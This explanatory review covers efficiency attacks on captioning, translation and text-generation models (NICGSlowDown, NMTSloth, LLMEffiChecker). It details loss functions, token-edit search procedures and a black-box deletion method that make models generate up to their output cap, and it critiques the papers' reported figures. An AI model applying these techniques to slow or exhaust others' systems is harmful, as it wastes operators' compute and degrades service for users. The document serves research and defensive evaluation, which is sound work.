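# Efficiency attacks on image captioning and machine translation: NICGSlowDown, NMTSloth and LLMEffiChecker

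## Why can a small change to an input make a captioning or translation model much slower?

An efficiency attack is an input designed to increase a machine-learning model's computing time or energy use, whether or not it affects the output's accuracy. Image-captioning models, which describe a picture in a sentence, and machine-translation models are vulnerable because the amount of computation they do varies from input to input. Both generate text one word or part of a word at a time and stop when they predict that the text is complete. If an attacker's change to the input delays that prediction, the model generates more text and takes longer to finish.

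*NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) slows captioning models by making small changes to images. *NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) slows translation models by editing one to three characters or words of a sentence. *LLMEffiChecker*, a later extension of NMTSloth, covers sentence completion and code generation as well as translation. In one NMTSloth example, inserting the letter "b" into one word of a German sentence increased a popular German-to-English model's translation time from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds.

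### The decoding loop

These captioning and translation models have two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the whole input once and turns it into an array of numbers, the hidden representation. The decoder then generates the text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each run of the decoder (a decoder call) produces one token.

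Chen and colleagues illustrate the process with a translation that reads "I Like Reading". The decoder starts from the hidden representation and a special start token, and produces "I". Given "I", it produces "Like", and given "Like", it produces "Reading". On the fourth call it produces the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which marks the end of the text, and decoding stops. The encoder has run once and the decoder four times.

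In code, this is a short loop with a counter:

1. Call the decoder with the hidden representation and the latest token.
2. Take the most probable next token.
3. If it is the EOS token, leave the loop.
4. Otherwise add it to the output and go back to step 1, unless the counter has reached the output cap.

The output cap is the maximum number of output tokens, which developers usually set as max_length in the model's configuration file. The loop ends when the model produces the EOS token or reaches the cap, and on ordinary inputs the EOS token nearly always comes first. The cap is there for the rare case in which the model would otherwise go on forever.

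Two inputs of the same size can therefore take very different amounts of computation. The encoder's work hardly changes, while the decoder's work grows with every extra output token. Chen and colleagues write that output length determines efficiency "instead of the input", which is slightly too strong, since a longer input does take more computation to read. A typing mistake can also lengthen the input slightly. For example, "Athazagoraphobia" is four tokens in a common English vocabulary, and one wrong letter turns it into seven. But three extra input tokens cannot account for a twentyfold delay, so the extra time has to come from the decoder's loop.

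### How a small edit moves the ending

At each call, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, picks the most probable token. Chen and colleagues report the probabilities for a short caption that takes six calls. The chosen tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.86, 0.56, 0.68, 0.77 and 0.91. The EOS token has a probability of 0.00 at the first four calls, 0.09 at the fifth and 0.91 at the sixth, when greedy decoding picks it and the caption ends.

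To lengthen this caption, an attacker only has to make some other token more probable than EOS at the sixth call, which does not require reducing that 0.91 to zero. The model then adds that token and makes a seventh call, starting from a text that was not part of the original caption. Since the probabilities at each call depend on the tokens before it, one different token can change everything that follows, and EOS may stay improbable for a long time. This feedback is the main reason why such a small edit can have such a large effect. Both NICGSlowDown and NMTSloth use it by lowering the probabilities of the tokens the model originally chose, along with the probability of EOS.

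NICGSlowDown describes the number of decoder calls as "non-deterministic", which could mislead a reader. Under greedy decoding, the same image always produces the same caption, and so the same number of calls, but that number can't be predicted from the size of the image.

Many translation systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations, extends each one at every step, and chooses the best at the end. Greedy decoding is beam search with a beam width of one. A wider beam requires more computation per step, but when the search ends still depends on EOS tokens and the length cap.

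The attacker's task has the same form for images and for text. Start from a seed input *x*, an ordinary image or sentence, and look for the change δ that solves

maximise Loops(*x* + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where Loops counts decoder calls and ε, the perturbation size, is the largest change allowed. For images, ε is a distance between pixel values. For text it is a number of edits, from one to three.

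How an attacker searches for δ depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, they have the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A gradient shows how much a slight change to each pixel, or to each number that represents a word inside the model, would raise or lower a chosen quantity. The attacks use the probability of the EOS token as that quantity because it changes smoothly, whereas the number of decoder calls is a whole number that most tiny changes don't affect. NICGSlowDown and NMTSloth both need white-box access. LLMEffiChecker has a mode for black-box access, where an attacker sees only the outputs. This mode deletes words from the sentence one at a time and measures how the output length changes.

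### Three measures of slowdown

The papers report slowdown as a percentage increase over the seed input. With *x* for the seed and *x′* for the altered version:

I-Loops = (Loops(*x′*) − Loops(*x*)) / Loops(*x*) × 100%

I-Latency and I-Energy are calculated the same way, with response time and energy in place of decoder calls. An increase of 100% means the amount has doubled, and 900% means it is ten times the original. The captioning paper uses the singular "I-Loop" and doesn't measure energy. For NMTSloth, Chen and colleagues measured energy use through software interfaces from Intel and Nvidia.

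I-Loops is the cleanest of the three measures because it does not depend on the machine, but it need not match the other two. Suppose the encoder takes time *E*, each decoder call takes time *D*, and the attack raises the number of calls from *n* to *n′*. Then I-Latency is (*n′* − *n*)*D* / (*E* + *nD*), which is always smaller than I-Loops, (*n′* − *n*) / *n*, and much smaller if the encoder is slow. This assumes that every call takes the same time. In a Transformer, the design behind most current translation models, each call also processes the tokens written so far, so later calls can take longer and latency can rise faster than the number of calls. A gap between the two percentages, in either direction, therefore does not indicate a mistake.

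### The ceiling

However good the attack, the loop cannot run past the output cap. Putting the cap in place of Loops(*x′*) gives the largest increase that is possible at all:

maximum I-Loops = (cap − normal length) / normal length × 100%

If a sentence's translation normally has 20 tokens and the model caps output at 512, the attack can add at most 492 tokens. That is 24.6 times the normal length, so I-Loops cannot exceed 2,460%. The table gives the same calculation for three normal lengths and the three caps that the captioning and NMTSloth experiments used.

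| Normal output | Cap of 60 (captioning) | Cap of 200 (two translation models) | Cap of 512 (one translation model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 500% | 1,900% | 5,020% |
| 20 tokens | 200% | 900% | 2,460% |
| 40 tokens | 50% | 400% | 1,180% |

The ceiling varies a hundredfold across this table even though the attack is the same. So if one model slows down by 300% and another by 2,500%, the second may be no easier to fool. Its developers may have set a higher cap, or its normal outputs may be shorter.

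The German example is consistent with this explanation. Translation took about 23 times as long, and the model can output at most 512 tokens. If time is roughly proportional to the number of decoder calls and the altered sentence's translation reached that limit, the normal translation was about 22 tokens long, which is an ordinary length for a sentence.

### What caps developers set

The cap limits the damage, so its usual value matters. Chen and colleagues looked at 1,455 translation models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. Hugging Face's software lets a developer stop the loop after a set number of tokens (max_length) or a set time (max_time). They obtained 1,438 configuration files, of which 1,400 set max_length, at values from 20 to 1,024. In 1,370 of the 1,400 (97.86%), the value was between 500 and 600.

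None of the configuration files set a time limit. Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences in hardware, since a limit in seconds that suits one machine would be wrong for another. The token cap is therefore the only setting in these files that stops a runaway translation.

The 97.86% figure probably reflects far fewer than 1,370 separate decisions, since one group copying a default from model to model would produce much the same result. Helsinki-NLP published eight of the ten most downloaded models in the survey, and all eight have a cap of 512. The other two are versions of Google's T5, with a cap of 300.

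The survey for LLMEffiChecker covered a wider class of models, those that Hugging Face lists as turning text into text, and its results were less uniform. Of 20,543 configuration files, 14,266 set max_length, at values from 8 to 16,896, and 63.44% of those were above 300. Again, no file set a time limit. The remaining 6,277 files, almost a third, set no cap. Models with these files are among the safer ones, because Hugging Face's software applies a default cap of 20 tokens, so an attacker can barely lengthen the output unless the developer raises the cap by hand. Many developers presumably do, as 20 tokens is too few for most purposes.

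Both surveys cover defaults in published files. A company that runs one of these models can set a different cap, or a time limit, in its own code. A lower cap may not be a good defence, because it also cuts off legitimate long outputs.

### Where the work came from

Researchers had begun to attack the speed of neural networks two years earlier. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) observed that inputs of equal size can take very different amounts of time and energy. They searched for the worst ones, which they called sponge examples because they soak up energy. They traced the difference to two causes. Some hardware saves work by skipping zeros inside the network, so an input that produces fewer zeros takes more work. The other cause was the decoding loop, which in their outline of a translation model runs until the end-of-sentence token appears, with no cap on the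 number of steps. They report slowing Microsoft's Azure translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds with a 50-character input, using only response times to guide the attack.

Other attacks target networks that skip parts of their computation when an input looks easy. *ILFO* (Haque, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020) attacked the energy use of such networks. The *ilfo project* page reports an increase of up to 100% of the remaining operations, so in the worst case the network skipped nothing. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) attacked image classifiers with several exits, which stop early once their confidence in a prediction is high enough. Its changes to images made nearly all the early exits useless and multiplied latency by 1.5 to 5 in a setup that split the model between a small device and the cloud. Hong, Kaya and colleagues also found that attacks on accuracy are no substitute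 for attacks on speed. One standard attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 89% to 10%, but the classifier then used its early exits more than before and ran faster.

An attack on an adaptive classifier can at most remove the speedup by forcing it to run the full network, which has a fixed size. An attack on a model that generates text can make it continue until it reaches the output cap, which may be twenty or more times the normal length. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, groups both kinds of attack into one family.

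Five people wrote both NICGSlowDown and NMTSloth. Three of them, Mirazul Haque, Cong Liu and Wei Yang, had earlier written ILFO with one other person. The other two are Zihe Song and Simin Chen, the first author, who is now an assistant professor at George Mason University. Chen received his doctorate from the University of Texas at Dallas, which both papers list as the authors' affiliation. NICGSlowDown appeared at CVPR 2022, a computer-vision conference, and NMTSloth at ESEC/FSE 2022, a software-engineering conference in Singapore. The same five people had already written a 2021 preprint, *TransSlowDown*, on efficiency attacks against translation systems.

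Shumailov and colleagues had already slowed translation models in 2020, so the NMTSloth paper's claim to be the first study of this weakness in translation systems needs qualifying. The 2020 inputs did not have to resemble anything a person would write; one of the illustrations is the string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/". NMTSloth added the survey of caps and the requirement to start from an ordinary sentence and change very little of it.

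NMTSloth and LLMEffiChecker, the translation papers, share a single entry on the preprint server arXiv. The entry first held NMTSloth and now opens on LLMEffiChecker, so an older citation can lead to a paper with a different title, more models and different numbers. NMTSloth surveys 1,455 models and LLMEffiChecker surveys more than 20,000, which is a quick way to tell them apart.

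## How does NICGSlowDown lengthen captions, and by how much?

NICGSlowDown takes an ordinary photograph and adjusts its pixels in 1,000 small steps so that a captioning model keeps writing. Across four models and two ways of limiting the change, it raised the number of decoder calls by 115% to 484%. To the earlier problem of maximising decoder calls within a limit ε on the change δ, Chen and colleagues add one condition:

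0 ≤ *x* + δ ≤ 1 for every pixel value

Pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), so the added condition keeps the result a valid image.

### Keeping the pixels valid

A gradient step can push a pixel value below 0 or above 1. The simple remedy is to clip the value back into range after every step. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, warn that clipping can work poorly with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because it changes the point from which the next step starts. NICGSlowDown uses their alternative, which is to search over a new variable *w* for each pixel value:

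*x* + δ = ½(tanh(*w*) + 1)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1. For example, a *w* of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, and a *w* of 2 gives about 0.98. The optimiser can so set *w* to any value without producing an invalid image. The search begins at *w* = arctanh(2*x* − 1), which reproduces the seed image exactly.

### Lowering the score of the EOS token

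At each call the decoder gives every token *k* in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, written ℓᵢ(*k*) for call *i*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: pᵢ(*k*) is exp(ℓᵢ(*k*)) divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary. For a caption that takes *n* calls, the attack minimises

EOS loss = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [ ℓᵢ(EOS) − Σₖ pᵢ(*k*) ℓᵢ(*k*) ]

The bracketed term is the EOS token's score minus the probability-weighted average score of all tokens. Reducing it lowers the EOS score relative to the other tokens' scores.

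A more obvious choice would be to minimise log pᵢ(EOS), the logarithm of the EOS probability. Lemma 1 in the paper connects the two. The gradient of log pᵢ(EOS) with respect to the image is

∇ℓᵢ(EOS) − Σₖ pᵢ(*k*) ∇ℓᵢ(*k*)

and the EOS loss has the same gradient, so both would move the pixels in the same direction. This holds only if one treats the weights pᵢ(*k*) as constants when differentiating, a condition the proof leaves out. Chen and colleagues describe the result as one loss converging to the other, but the values remain different. They differ by the entropy of pᵢ, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the weights can vary, minimising the EOS loss therefore also favours confident predictions.

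Chen and colleagues chose this form to avoid computing the softmax over a large vocabulary. It probably doesn't avoid that computation, because the weights in the average are softmax probabilities.

### Changing the words that lead to the ending

Lowering the probability of EOS alone is hard. In the six-call caption from the previous section, "A dog runs in snow", EOS has a probability of 0.91 at the sixth call, and no other token the paper lists for that call has more than 0.01. For one of those tokens to become more likely than EOS, the attack must reduce the gap between their logits by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. As long as the first five words stay the same, the sixth call follows a description that is already complete.

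The fourth call is a much easier target. There "in" has a probability of 0.68 and "a" has 0.21, so a shift of ln(0.68/0.21), about 1.2, is enough to produce "A dog runs a". EOS is an unlikely continuation of that. NICGSlowDown therefore adds a second loss, which lowers the score of whichever token oᵢ the model currently chooses at each call:

dependency loss = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [ ℓᵢ(oᵢ) − Σₖ pᵢ(*k*) ℓᵢ(*k*) ]

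The attack minimises the EOS loss plus a weight λ times the dependency loss. It needs both because lowering only the probability of "snow" at the fifth call could end the caption early, at "A dog runs in". At that call, "snow" has a probability of 0.77, and the next most probable token listed is EOS, with 0.09.

Chen and colleagues don't report results without the dependency loss, so we don't know how much it contributes to their numbers. Gao, Bai and colleagues tested a related design on a newer model, BLIP-2, in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (2024). Delaying EOS alone produced captions of 119 tokens on average, and adding two other losses that disrupt the original wording raised the average to 227.

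The program behind the experiments may not use these exact formulas. An anonymous set of notes on reproducing the work, *NICGSlowDown [CVPR22]*, quotes code that minimises −log(1 − *s*), where *s* is the probability of EOS plus that of the chosen token (counted once if they are the same). This loss has the same aim but pushes hardest at different steps. Under the published formulas, with the weights held constant, the push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p. For EOS, that is 1.00 at each of the first four calls, where it had no chance of appearing, and 0.09 at the sixth, where it was chosen. In the quoted code the push is proportional to p, which gives 0.91 at the sixth call. The quoted code seems better suited to the task and, if the quotation is accurate, also produced the results below.

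### Limiting the visible change

The last part of the method is a penalty on changes larger than ε:

penalty = max(0, ‖δ‖ − ε)

Small changes cost nothing, and beyond the limit the cost grows in proportion to the excess. The attack adds this penalty, multiplied by another weight, to the two losses on token scores. The paper writes λ for both weights. Each of the 1,000 iterations then goes as follows:

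1. Compute the altered image from *w*.
2. Run the captioning model on it and compute the EOS and dependency losses.
3. Measure the change from the seed image and compute the penalty.
4. Find the gradient of the total with respect to *w*, and move *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the total.

Step 4 of the printed algorithm has a plus sign, which would raise the total and make the caption more likely to end. The sign is presumably a misprint, since the text describes the step as minimisation.

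### The experiments

Chen and colleagues trained four models on captioned photographs. Models A and B used Flickr8k, which has 8,000 images, and models C and D used the much larger MS-COCO. Each model has a convolutional network as its encoder: ResNeXt for A, GoogLeNet for B, MobileNets for C and ResNet for D. The decoders are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which carry a memory from one token to the next, with an attention mechanism that picks out parts of the image. The paper lists an LSTM, a type of RNN, for A and C and a plain RNN for B and D. Labels in its appendix swap the decoders of C and D, so comparisons between decoder types are unreliable.

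The output cap was 60 tokens because the longest training caption had 53. Human captions vary too much in length for a tight cap. In MS-COCO, one photograph has a 2-word caption and another has a 37-word caption. Two people described the same picture of racing trucks in 2 words and 16 words.

Chen and colleagues compared NICGSlowDown with two attacks designed to reduce accuracy, PGD and CW (Carlini and Wagner's method), and with four ordinary kinds of image corruption: quantisation, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and feature squeezing. They timed the models on an Intel Xeon processor and an Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card.

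NICGSlowDown measures the size of a change in two ways. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, with a limit of 40. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, with a limit of 0.03. The table's last column gives the fall in BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences a caption shares with human-written ones.

| Model, norm | Decoder calls | Best comparison method, decoder calls | CPU time | GPU time | Fall in BLEU |
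|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, L2 | +483.86% | +87.30% | +198.76% | +290.40% | 100.00% |
| A, L∞ | +354.11% | +44.88% | +202.81% | +241.90% | 93.08% |
| B, L2 | +481.32% | +18.62% | +87.37% | +223.38% | 99.02% |
| B, L∞ | +271.19% | +36.74% | +8.32% | +71.77% | 90.94% |
| C, L2 | +433.58% | +48.48% | +155.61% | +297.37% | 98.77% |
| C, L∞ | +379.81% | +62.89% | +90.73% | +211.41% | 90.95% |
| D, L2 | +408.90% | +19.07% | +155.49% | +192.58% | 91.43% |
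| D, L∞ | +115.02% | +74.09% | +21.45% | +55.36% | 69.15% |

NICGSlowDown produced the largest increase in decoder calls in every row. The image corruptions changed the number of calls by −8.35% to +11.94%, so random damage to an image does not produce a comparable increase. The accuracy attacks lengthened captions somewhat, and on model D under L∞ the CW attack came fairly close to NICGSlowDown.

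The lengthened captions are also useless. BLEU scores fell from an already low 0.10 to 0.20 to between 0.00 and 0.03. Length alone explains some of this drop, because BLEU measures matches as a share of the whole output. A good ten-word caption followed by fifty irrelevant words would lose roughly 85% of its score. Under L2 the scores fell by 91% to 100%, which suggests that the attack destroyed the original description as well as extending it. The dependency loss would be expected to have this effect, and anyone who reads the output will notice that something is wrong.

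NICGSlowDown changed images by an average of 4.64 under L2 and 0.04 under L∞. The L∞ figure is about ten of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Chen and colleagues judged the changes imperceptible after looking at six randomly selected examples, and report no test with other viewers.

The L∞ average is above its limit of 0.03, which is possible because the penalty discourages large changes without forbidding them. The L2 average is far below its limit of 40. The code quoted in *NICGSlowDown [CVPR22]* would explain this, because it compares the squared distance with 40, which makes the real limit about 6.3. For L∞, the quoted code mistakenly uses the position of the largest change instead of its size, which would leave the penalty with no effect. In the notes' own rerun on Flickr8k, the attack slowed both models, and BLEU fell by 69% to 100%.

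### What the 483.86% measures

The largest latency increases in Chen and colleagues' results table are 202.81% on the CPU and 297.37% on the GPU, so at worst captioning took about four times as long as normal. In their abstract, they present 483.86% as an increase in latency, which would mean nearly six times as long, but the table lists that number as the increase in decoder calls for model A.

The 483.86% increase also probably reflects the output cap more than the strength of the attack. If every attacked caption reached the 60-token cap, the ceiling formula from the previous section gives a normal length of 60 / 5.8386, or about 10.3 tokens. This is an inference, as the paper doesn't report average caption lengths, but it is plausible. Gao and colleagues measured an average of 10.03 tokens for another captioning model, BLIP, on MS-COCO.

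Chen and colleagues also repeated the attack with three values of λ, which is the weight on the penalty in the quoted code. Model A's increase under L2 was 483.86% each time. This would happen if every caption had already reached the cap, but also if the penalty stayed at zero throughout. Models A and B share a dataset, and their increases under L2 differ by less than three percentage points, which also fits the explanation that captions reached the cap. Some of C's and D's captions, however, must have stopped short of the cap at the standard setting, because the increases for those models were slightly larger at the lowest weight (435.56% and 410.23%).

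If the explanation holds for model A, the same attack would have scored about 416% with a cap of 53, the length of the longest training caption.

### Why the time rises less than the number of calls

Under the simple timing model from the previous section, with a fixed time for the encoder and an equal time for each decoder call, dividing the percentage increase in time by the percentage increase in decoder calls gives the share of normal time that goes to decoding. For model A under L2:

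CPU: 198.76 / 483.86 ≈ 41%

GPU: 290.40 / 483.86 ≈ 60%

These shares are inferences too, since Chen and colleagues did not time the encoder and decoder separately. The shares plausibly differ because a GPU speeds up the encoder, which can process many parts of an image at once, more than the decoder, which must write one token after another. This would also explain why the attack had a larger effect on GPU time than on CPU time in every row.

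The calculation is rough. The shares should not depend on how the attacker limits the change to the image, but model A's L∞ results imply 57% and 68%, and model B's CPU results imply 18% under L2 and 3% under L∞. Noise in the timings is a likely reason. JPEG compression doesn't depend on the norm, and for model A it cut the number of decoder calls by 5.25% in both sets of results, so the images were presumably identical. Yet CPU time fell by 3.28% in one set and by 15.45% in the other. According to *NICGSlowDown [CVPR22]*, the code times each image once on the CPU and five times on the GPU.

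The GPU timings also seem to be biased upwards, although the decoder-call figures do not have this problem. GPU time increased in all 32 of the paper's results for the four corruptions, by 13% on average, while decoder calls rose by only 0.3% on average. In the most extreme case, Gaussian noise on model D raised decoder calls by 0.24% and GPU time by 31.16%. An error of this size hardly matters to an increase of 290%, but it makes the 55% for model D under L∞ much less certain.

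### Limits of the study

Chen and colleagues tested NICGSlowDown only with white-box access. They justify this by saying that the method is a tool for evaluating models. They did not test whether images made for one model also slow down another, so they say they can't conclude that the attack works in a black-box setting. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) later tested such transfers between newer vision-language models in *VLMInferSlow*, and output length changed by only −9.4% to +11.6%.

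Chen and colleagues warn of mobile apps that describe a scene to a blind person crossing a road, but they took none of their measurements on phones.

The four models were also an older design by 2022, with recurrent decoders and vocabularies of 2,633 and 11,569 tokens. Many newer models pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same image can produce a different caption each time. Gao and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to optimise against specific output tokens, as the dependency loss does.

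## How do NMTSloth and LLMEffiChecker find slow sentences, and how slow are they?

An attack on a captioning model can nudge every pixel by a tiny amount, but a sentence has nothing like a slightly brighter pixel. A letter or word either changes or stays the same. NMTSloth therefore uses gradients only as a guide to promising edits, and then runs the translation model on the edited sentences to see which one produces the longest output. In the method of Chen and colleagues, each round changes one token of the seed sentence:

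1. Find the critical token, the one that seems to have the most influence on output length.
2. Make a list of edited sentences, each with a different change to that token.
3. Run the model on all of them and keep the sentence with the longest output.

The number of rounds equals the perturbation size ε, which ranges from one to three. Feng, Han and colleagues kept this loop in *LLMEffiChecker*, added a black-box way to do the first step, and tested nine models instead of three.

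### Finding the critical token

With white-box access, the first step starts from a score for the model's current output of *n* tokens:

f(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [ pᵢ(EOS) + pᵢ(oᵢ) ]

As before, pᵢ(EOS) and pᵢ(oᵢ) are the probabilities of the EOS token and the chosen token at decoder call *i*. The search tries to lower f for the same reasons that NICGSlowDown combines two losses.

For the six-call caption in the first section, the EOS probabilities add up to 1.00 and those of the chosen tokens to 4.76, so f would be (1.00 + 4.76) / 6 = 0.96. Most of that total comes from the chosen tokens, so f mostly measures how much probability the model gives its current wording.

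Inside the model, each input token is a list of numbers, its embedding. The importance of a token *t* is the sum of the derivatives of f with respect to those numbers:

g(*t*) = Σ_d ∂f / ∂e_d(*t*)

Adding up signed derivatives is questionable. If raising one number would increase f strongly and raising another would reduce it just as strongly, their derivatives cancel out, and the token looks unimportant even though f is very sensitive to it. Using the length of the gradient vector would avoid this problem.

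### Three kinds of edit

A character edit inserts one character into the critical token. NMTSloth lists every letter and digit at every position, so with 26 letters and 10 digits, "understand" gives 11 × 36 = 396 candidates. The paper's examples also include an inserted hyphen, so the real list may be longer.

A structure edit replaces the token with a word suggested by BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, and keeps the sentence's grammatical structure. For example, "group" becomes "team" in "Our group is detecting bugs".

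A token edit can use any token in the vocabulary. To choose one, NMTSloth estimates how replacing *t* with another token *u* would change f:

I(*t* → *u*) = Σ_d [ E_d(*u*) − E_d(*t*) ] × ∂f / ∂e_d(*t*)

E_d is the *d*-th number in a token's embedding. I is a first-order approximation of the change in f, and would be exact if f were linear in the embedding. A good replacement should therefore have a strongly negative I. The printed rule instead picks the token with the largest I, which is expected to make the original ending and wording more likely.

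Both the conference paper and the journal article print the rule this way. This is probably a notation error that reversing the sign would fix. The file my_attack.py, which implements NMTSloth in the public code of Chen and colleagues, would show which sign the experiments used. The large slowdowns below don't establish which sign was used, because the third step keeps the longest output from any list it receives.

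Chen and colleagues' description of the edits as unnoticeable is fair for an extra letter, which looks like a typing mistake, but not for every token edit. One of their token edits produces "Do Hello know who Rie Miyazawa is?" Structure edits preserve the grammar but can change the meaning. In one of LLMEffiChecker's examples, a request for code that returns the sum of all divisors of a number becomes a request for "the death of all divisors".

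### Searching without gradients

LLMEffiChecker's black-box version deletes each token of the sentence in turn and scores it by the change in output length:

γ(*t*) = | length without *t* − original length |

The token with the largest γ is the critical one. Because γ uses an absolute value, a token whose removal shortens the output counts as much as one whose removal lengthens it. This step takes 21 runs for a sentence of 20 tokens.

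Character and structure edits then work as before. Feng and colleagues can't use the formula for I to choose token edits, so they draw replacements at random from the vocabulary and again keep the one that produces the longest output.

### Results on nine models

Chen and colleagues tested one translation model each from Helsinki-NLP, AllenAI and Google (T5). Feng and colleagues added three more translation models (U-DL, FairSeq and MarianMT), two models that completed sentences (Flan-T5 and LaMini-GPT), and CodeGen, which writes Python code. All are small, with downloads of about 1 GB or less. Each model received 1,000 seeds, except CodeGen, which received 427 programming problems.

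For comparison, both studies ran four methods designed to find wrong outputs. Seq2Sick replaces tokens to make the output entirely different, and SynError adds typing errors. SIT and TransRepair make similar sentences and check their outputs for inconsistencies.

The table gives the average increase in decoder calls from a single edit. The last column gives the largest increase from any of the four comparison methods at the same setting.

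| Model | Listed cap | Character | Token | Structure | Token, black-box | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | 564% | 2,698% | 142% | 2,557% | 19% |
| AllenAI | 200 | 35% | 25% | 66% | 71% | 7% |
| T5 | 200 | 169% | 307% | 78% | 319% | 7% |
| U-DL | 200 | 258% | 604% | 407% | 503% | 17% |
| FairSeq | 200 | 23% | 34% | 19% | 42% | 1% |
| MarianMT | 512 | 54% | 232% | 43% | 223% | 3% |
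| Flan-T5 | 300 | 328% | 1,210% | 555% | 1,242% | 88% |
| LaMini-GPT | 200 | 323% | 369% | 347% | 242% | 154% |
| CodeGen | 200 | 110% | 182% | 176% | 118% | 78% |

One white-box token edit made Helsinki-NLP's model make 28 times as many decoder calls as normal. The same kind of edit lengthened AllenAI's outputs by a quarter and FairSeq's by a third. Across the nine models, the median increase in decoder calls was 307%, or about four times the normal number.

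The attack also slowed the models at every token-selection setting that Feng and colleagues tested. They varied the beam width from 1 to 5 and, in a separate test, let the models pick tokens at random, at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 (a higher temperature means more randomness). The attack worked slightly better with a beam width of 1 and at the lowest temperature.

Decoder calls are safer to compare than timings. With two black-box character edits, AllenAI's decoder calls rose by 84% and its CPU energy use by 132%, but its CPU time rose by 936%, which is almost certainly a measurement error. The GPU timings also mix two experiments. Chen and colleagues used Nvidia 1080 Ti cards and Feng and colleagues list A4500 cards, yet both papers give white-box results for the first three models that are identical to two decimal places. Feng and colleagues evidently reused the earlier measurements.

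### How much of the difference comes from the cap

The largest increases for individual sentences match the ceiling formula exactly. Helsinki-NLP's maximum of 12,700% comes from an output that grew from 4 tokens to 512, and U-DL's maximum of 4,900% from one that grew from 4 to 200. These increases are less serious than they sound for whoever runs the model, because the outputs take no more computation than any others that reach the cap.

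The same arithmetic suggests that two models ran with lower output caps than the paper lists. T5's largest increases all correspond to outputs of 115 tokens. For example, 1,816.67% is an increase from 6 tokens to 115, and 945.45% is an increase from 11 to 115. Flan-T5's maximum increase of 2,757.14% corresponds to 7 tokens growing to 200, though the paper lists a cap of 300.

This would explain why T5 seems half as vulnerable as U-DL. White-box token edits produced an average increase of 328.94% for T5 and 642.38% for U-DL, and neither figure changed between two edits and three, probably because both models had already reached their caps on nearly every sentence. If so, normal translations averaged 115 / 4.2894 ≈ 26.8 tokens for T5 and 200 / 7.4238 ≈ 26.9 for U-DL. The two models translated sentences from the same dataset, so the close match supports the explanation. With equal caps, their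 increases would have been about the same.

Helsinki-NLP's result is inflated by its short normal translations. Three token edits raised its decoder calls by 3,918% on average. Outputs are capped at 512 tokens, so its normal translations must have averaged at most 12.7 tokens. If they had averaged 27, the increase could not have exceeded about 1,800%.

Caps and lengths don't fully explain the differences between models. FairSeq and U-DL have the same cap and translated sentences from the same dataset, yet a one-token edit added 34% to FairSeq's decoder calls and 604% to U-DL's. MarianMT has the same high cap as Helsinki-NLP but slowed down by only 232%. FairSeq and MarianMT are harder to slow down, and neither paper explains why.

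Even the resistant models slow down on some sentences. A single black-box token edit raised AllenAI's decoder calls by up to 1,233% and FairSeq's by up to 770%. These increases correspond to outputs growing from 15 and 23 tokens, respectively, to the 200-token cap.

For LaMini-GPT and CodeGen, CPU time rose much more than decoder calls. One token edit raised LaMini-GPT's decoder calls by 369% and its CPU time by 2,539%, and CodeGen's by 182% and 578%. These are the only two decoder-only models tested, which means they have no separate encoder and continue directly from the prompt. Feng and colleagues mention that such models return the prompt as part of their output. If the researchers counted the prompt's tokens as decoder calls, the percentages for calls would be far too low. For LaMini-GPT, a prompt of about 36 tokens with a normal completion of 6 would roughly reproduce both figures.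 For Flan-T5, which completed sentences from the same dataset but has an encoder, calls and CPU time rose by nearly the same amount (1,210% and 1,230%).

### The ranges in the abstracts

Chen and colleagues summarise NMTSloth's effect as an increase in latency of 85% to 3,153% from one edit. The upper figure is the increase in Helsinki-NLP's CPU time with token edits. The lower figure matches T5's result with structure edits, as does the lower figure for energy. The range roughly covers the most effective kind of edit for each model, which for AllenAI's is the structure edit, at 86%. It leaves out smaller average results, such as the 27% by which character edits slowed AllenAI's model on the CPU.

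LLMEffiChecker's ranges are less reliable. For one edit, the abstract gives an average latency increase of 325% to 3,244%, and the introduction gives 322% to 3,154% for CPU latency. The introduction's list of contributions gives 291% to 12,536%. The preprint by Feng and colleagues has the same three ranges as the journal version.

Only the figure of 3,154% agrees with the results table. The lower ends of the ranges can't be right, even counting only the best edit for each model, because one edit raised FairSeq's CPU time by at most 33%. The largest increase for a single sentence was also higher than 12,536%, since LaMini-GPT's CPU time rose by as much as 18,319%.

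Helsinki-NLP dominates the averages over several models. One white-box token edit raised CPU time by an average of 745% across the six translation models, but the average is 263% without Helsinki-NLP.

### How often the attack succeeds

An average can hide a mixture of huge successes and complete failures, so both studies also report a degradation success ratio. An edited sentence counts as a success if

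Loops(*x′*) − Loops(*x*) ≥ λ × MSE

where MSE is the mean squared error of the number of decoder calls among seeds of the same input length, and λ sets how strict the test is. At λ = 3, the average ratio is 68.9% for NMTSloth and 72.32% for LLMEffiChecker. For U-DL at λ = 5, every version of LLMEffiChecker succeeded on more than half of the seeds, and every comparison method on fewer than 5%.

Both papers justify λ = 3 by stating that 99.73% of inputs lie within three times the MSE. But that percentage is the share of values in a normal distribution that lie within three standard deviations of the mean, and the MSE is a squared quantity. If output lengths have a standard deviation of 5 tokens, three standard deviations is 15 tokens, while three times the MSE is 75.

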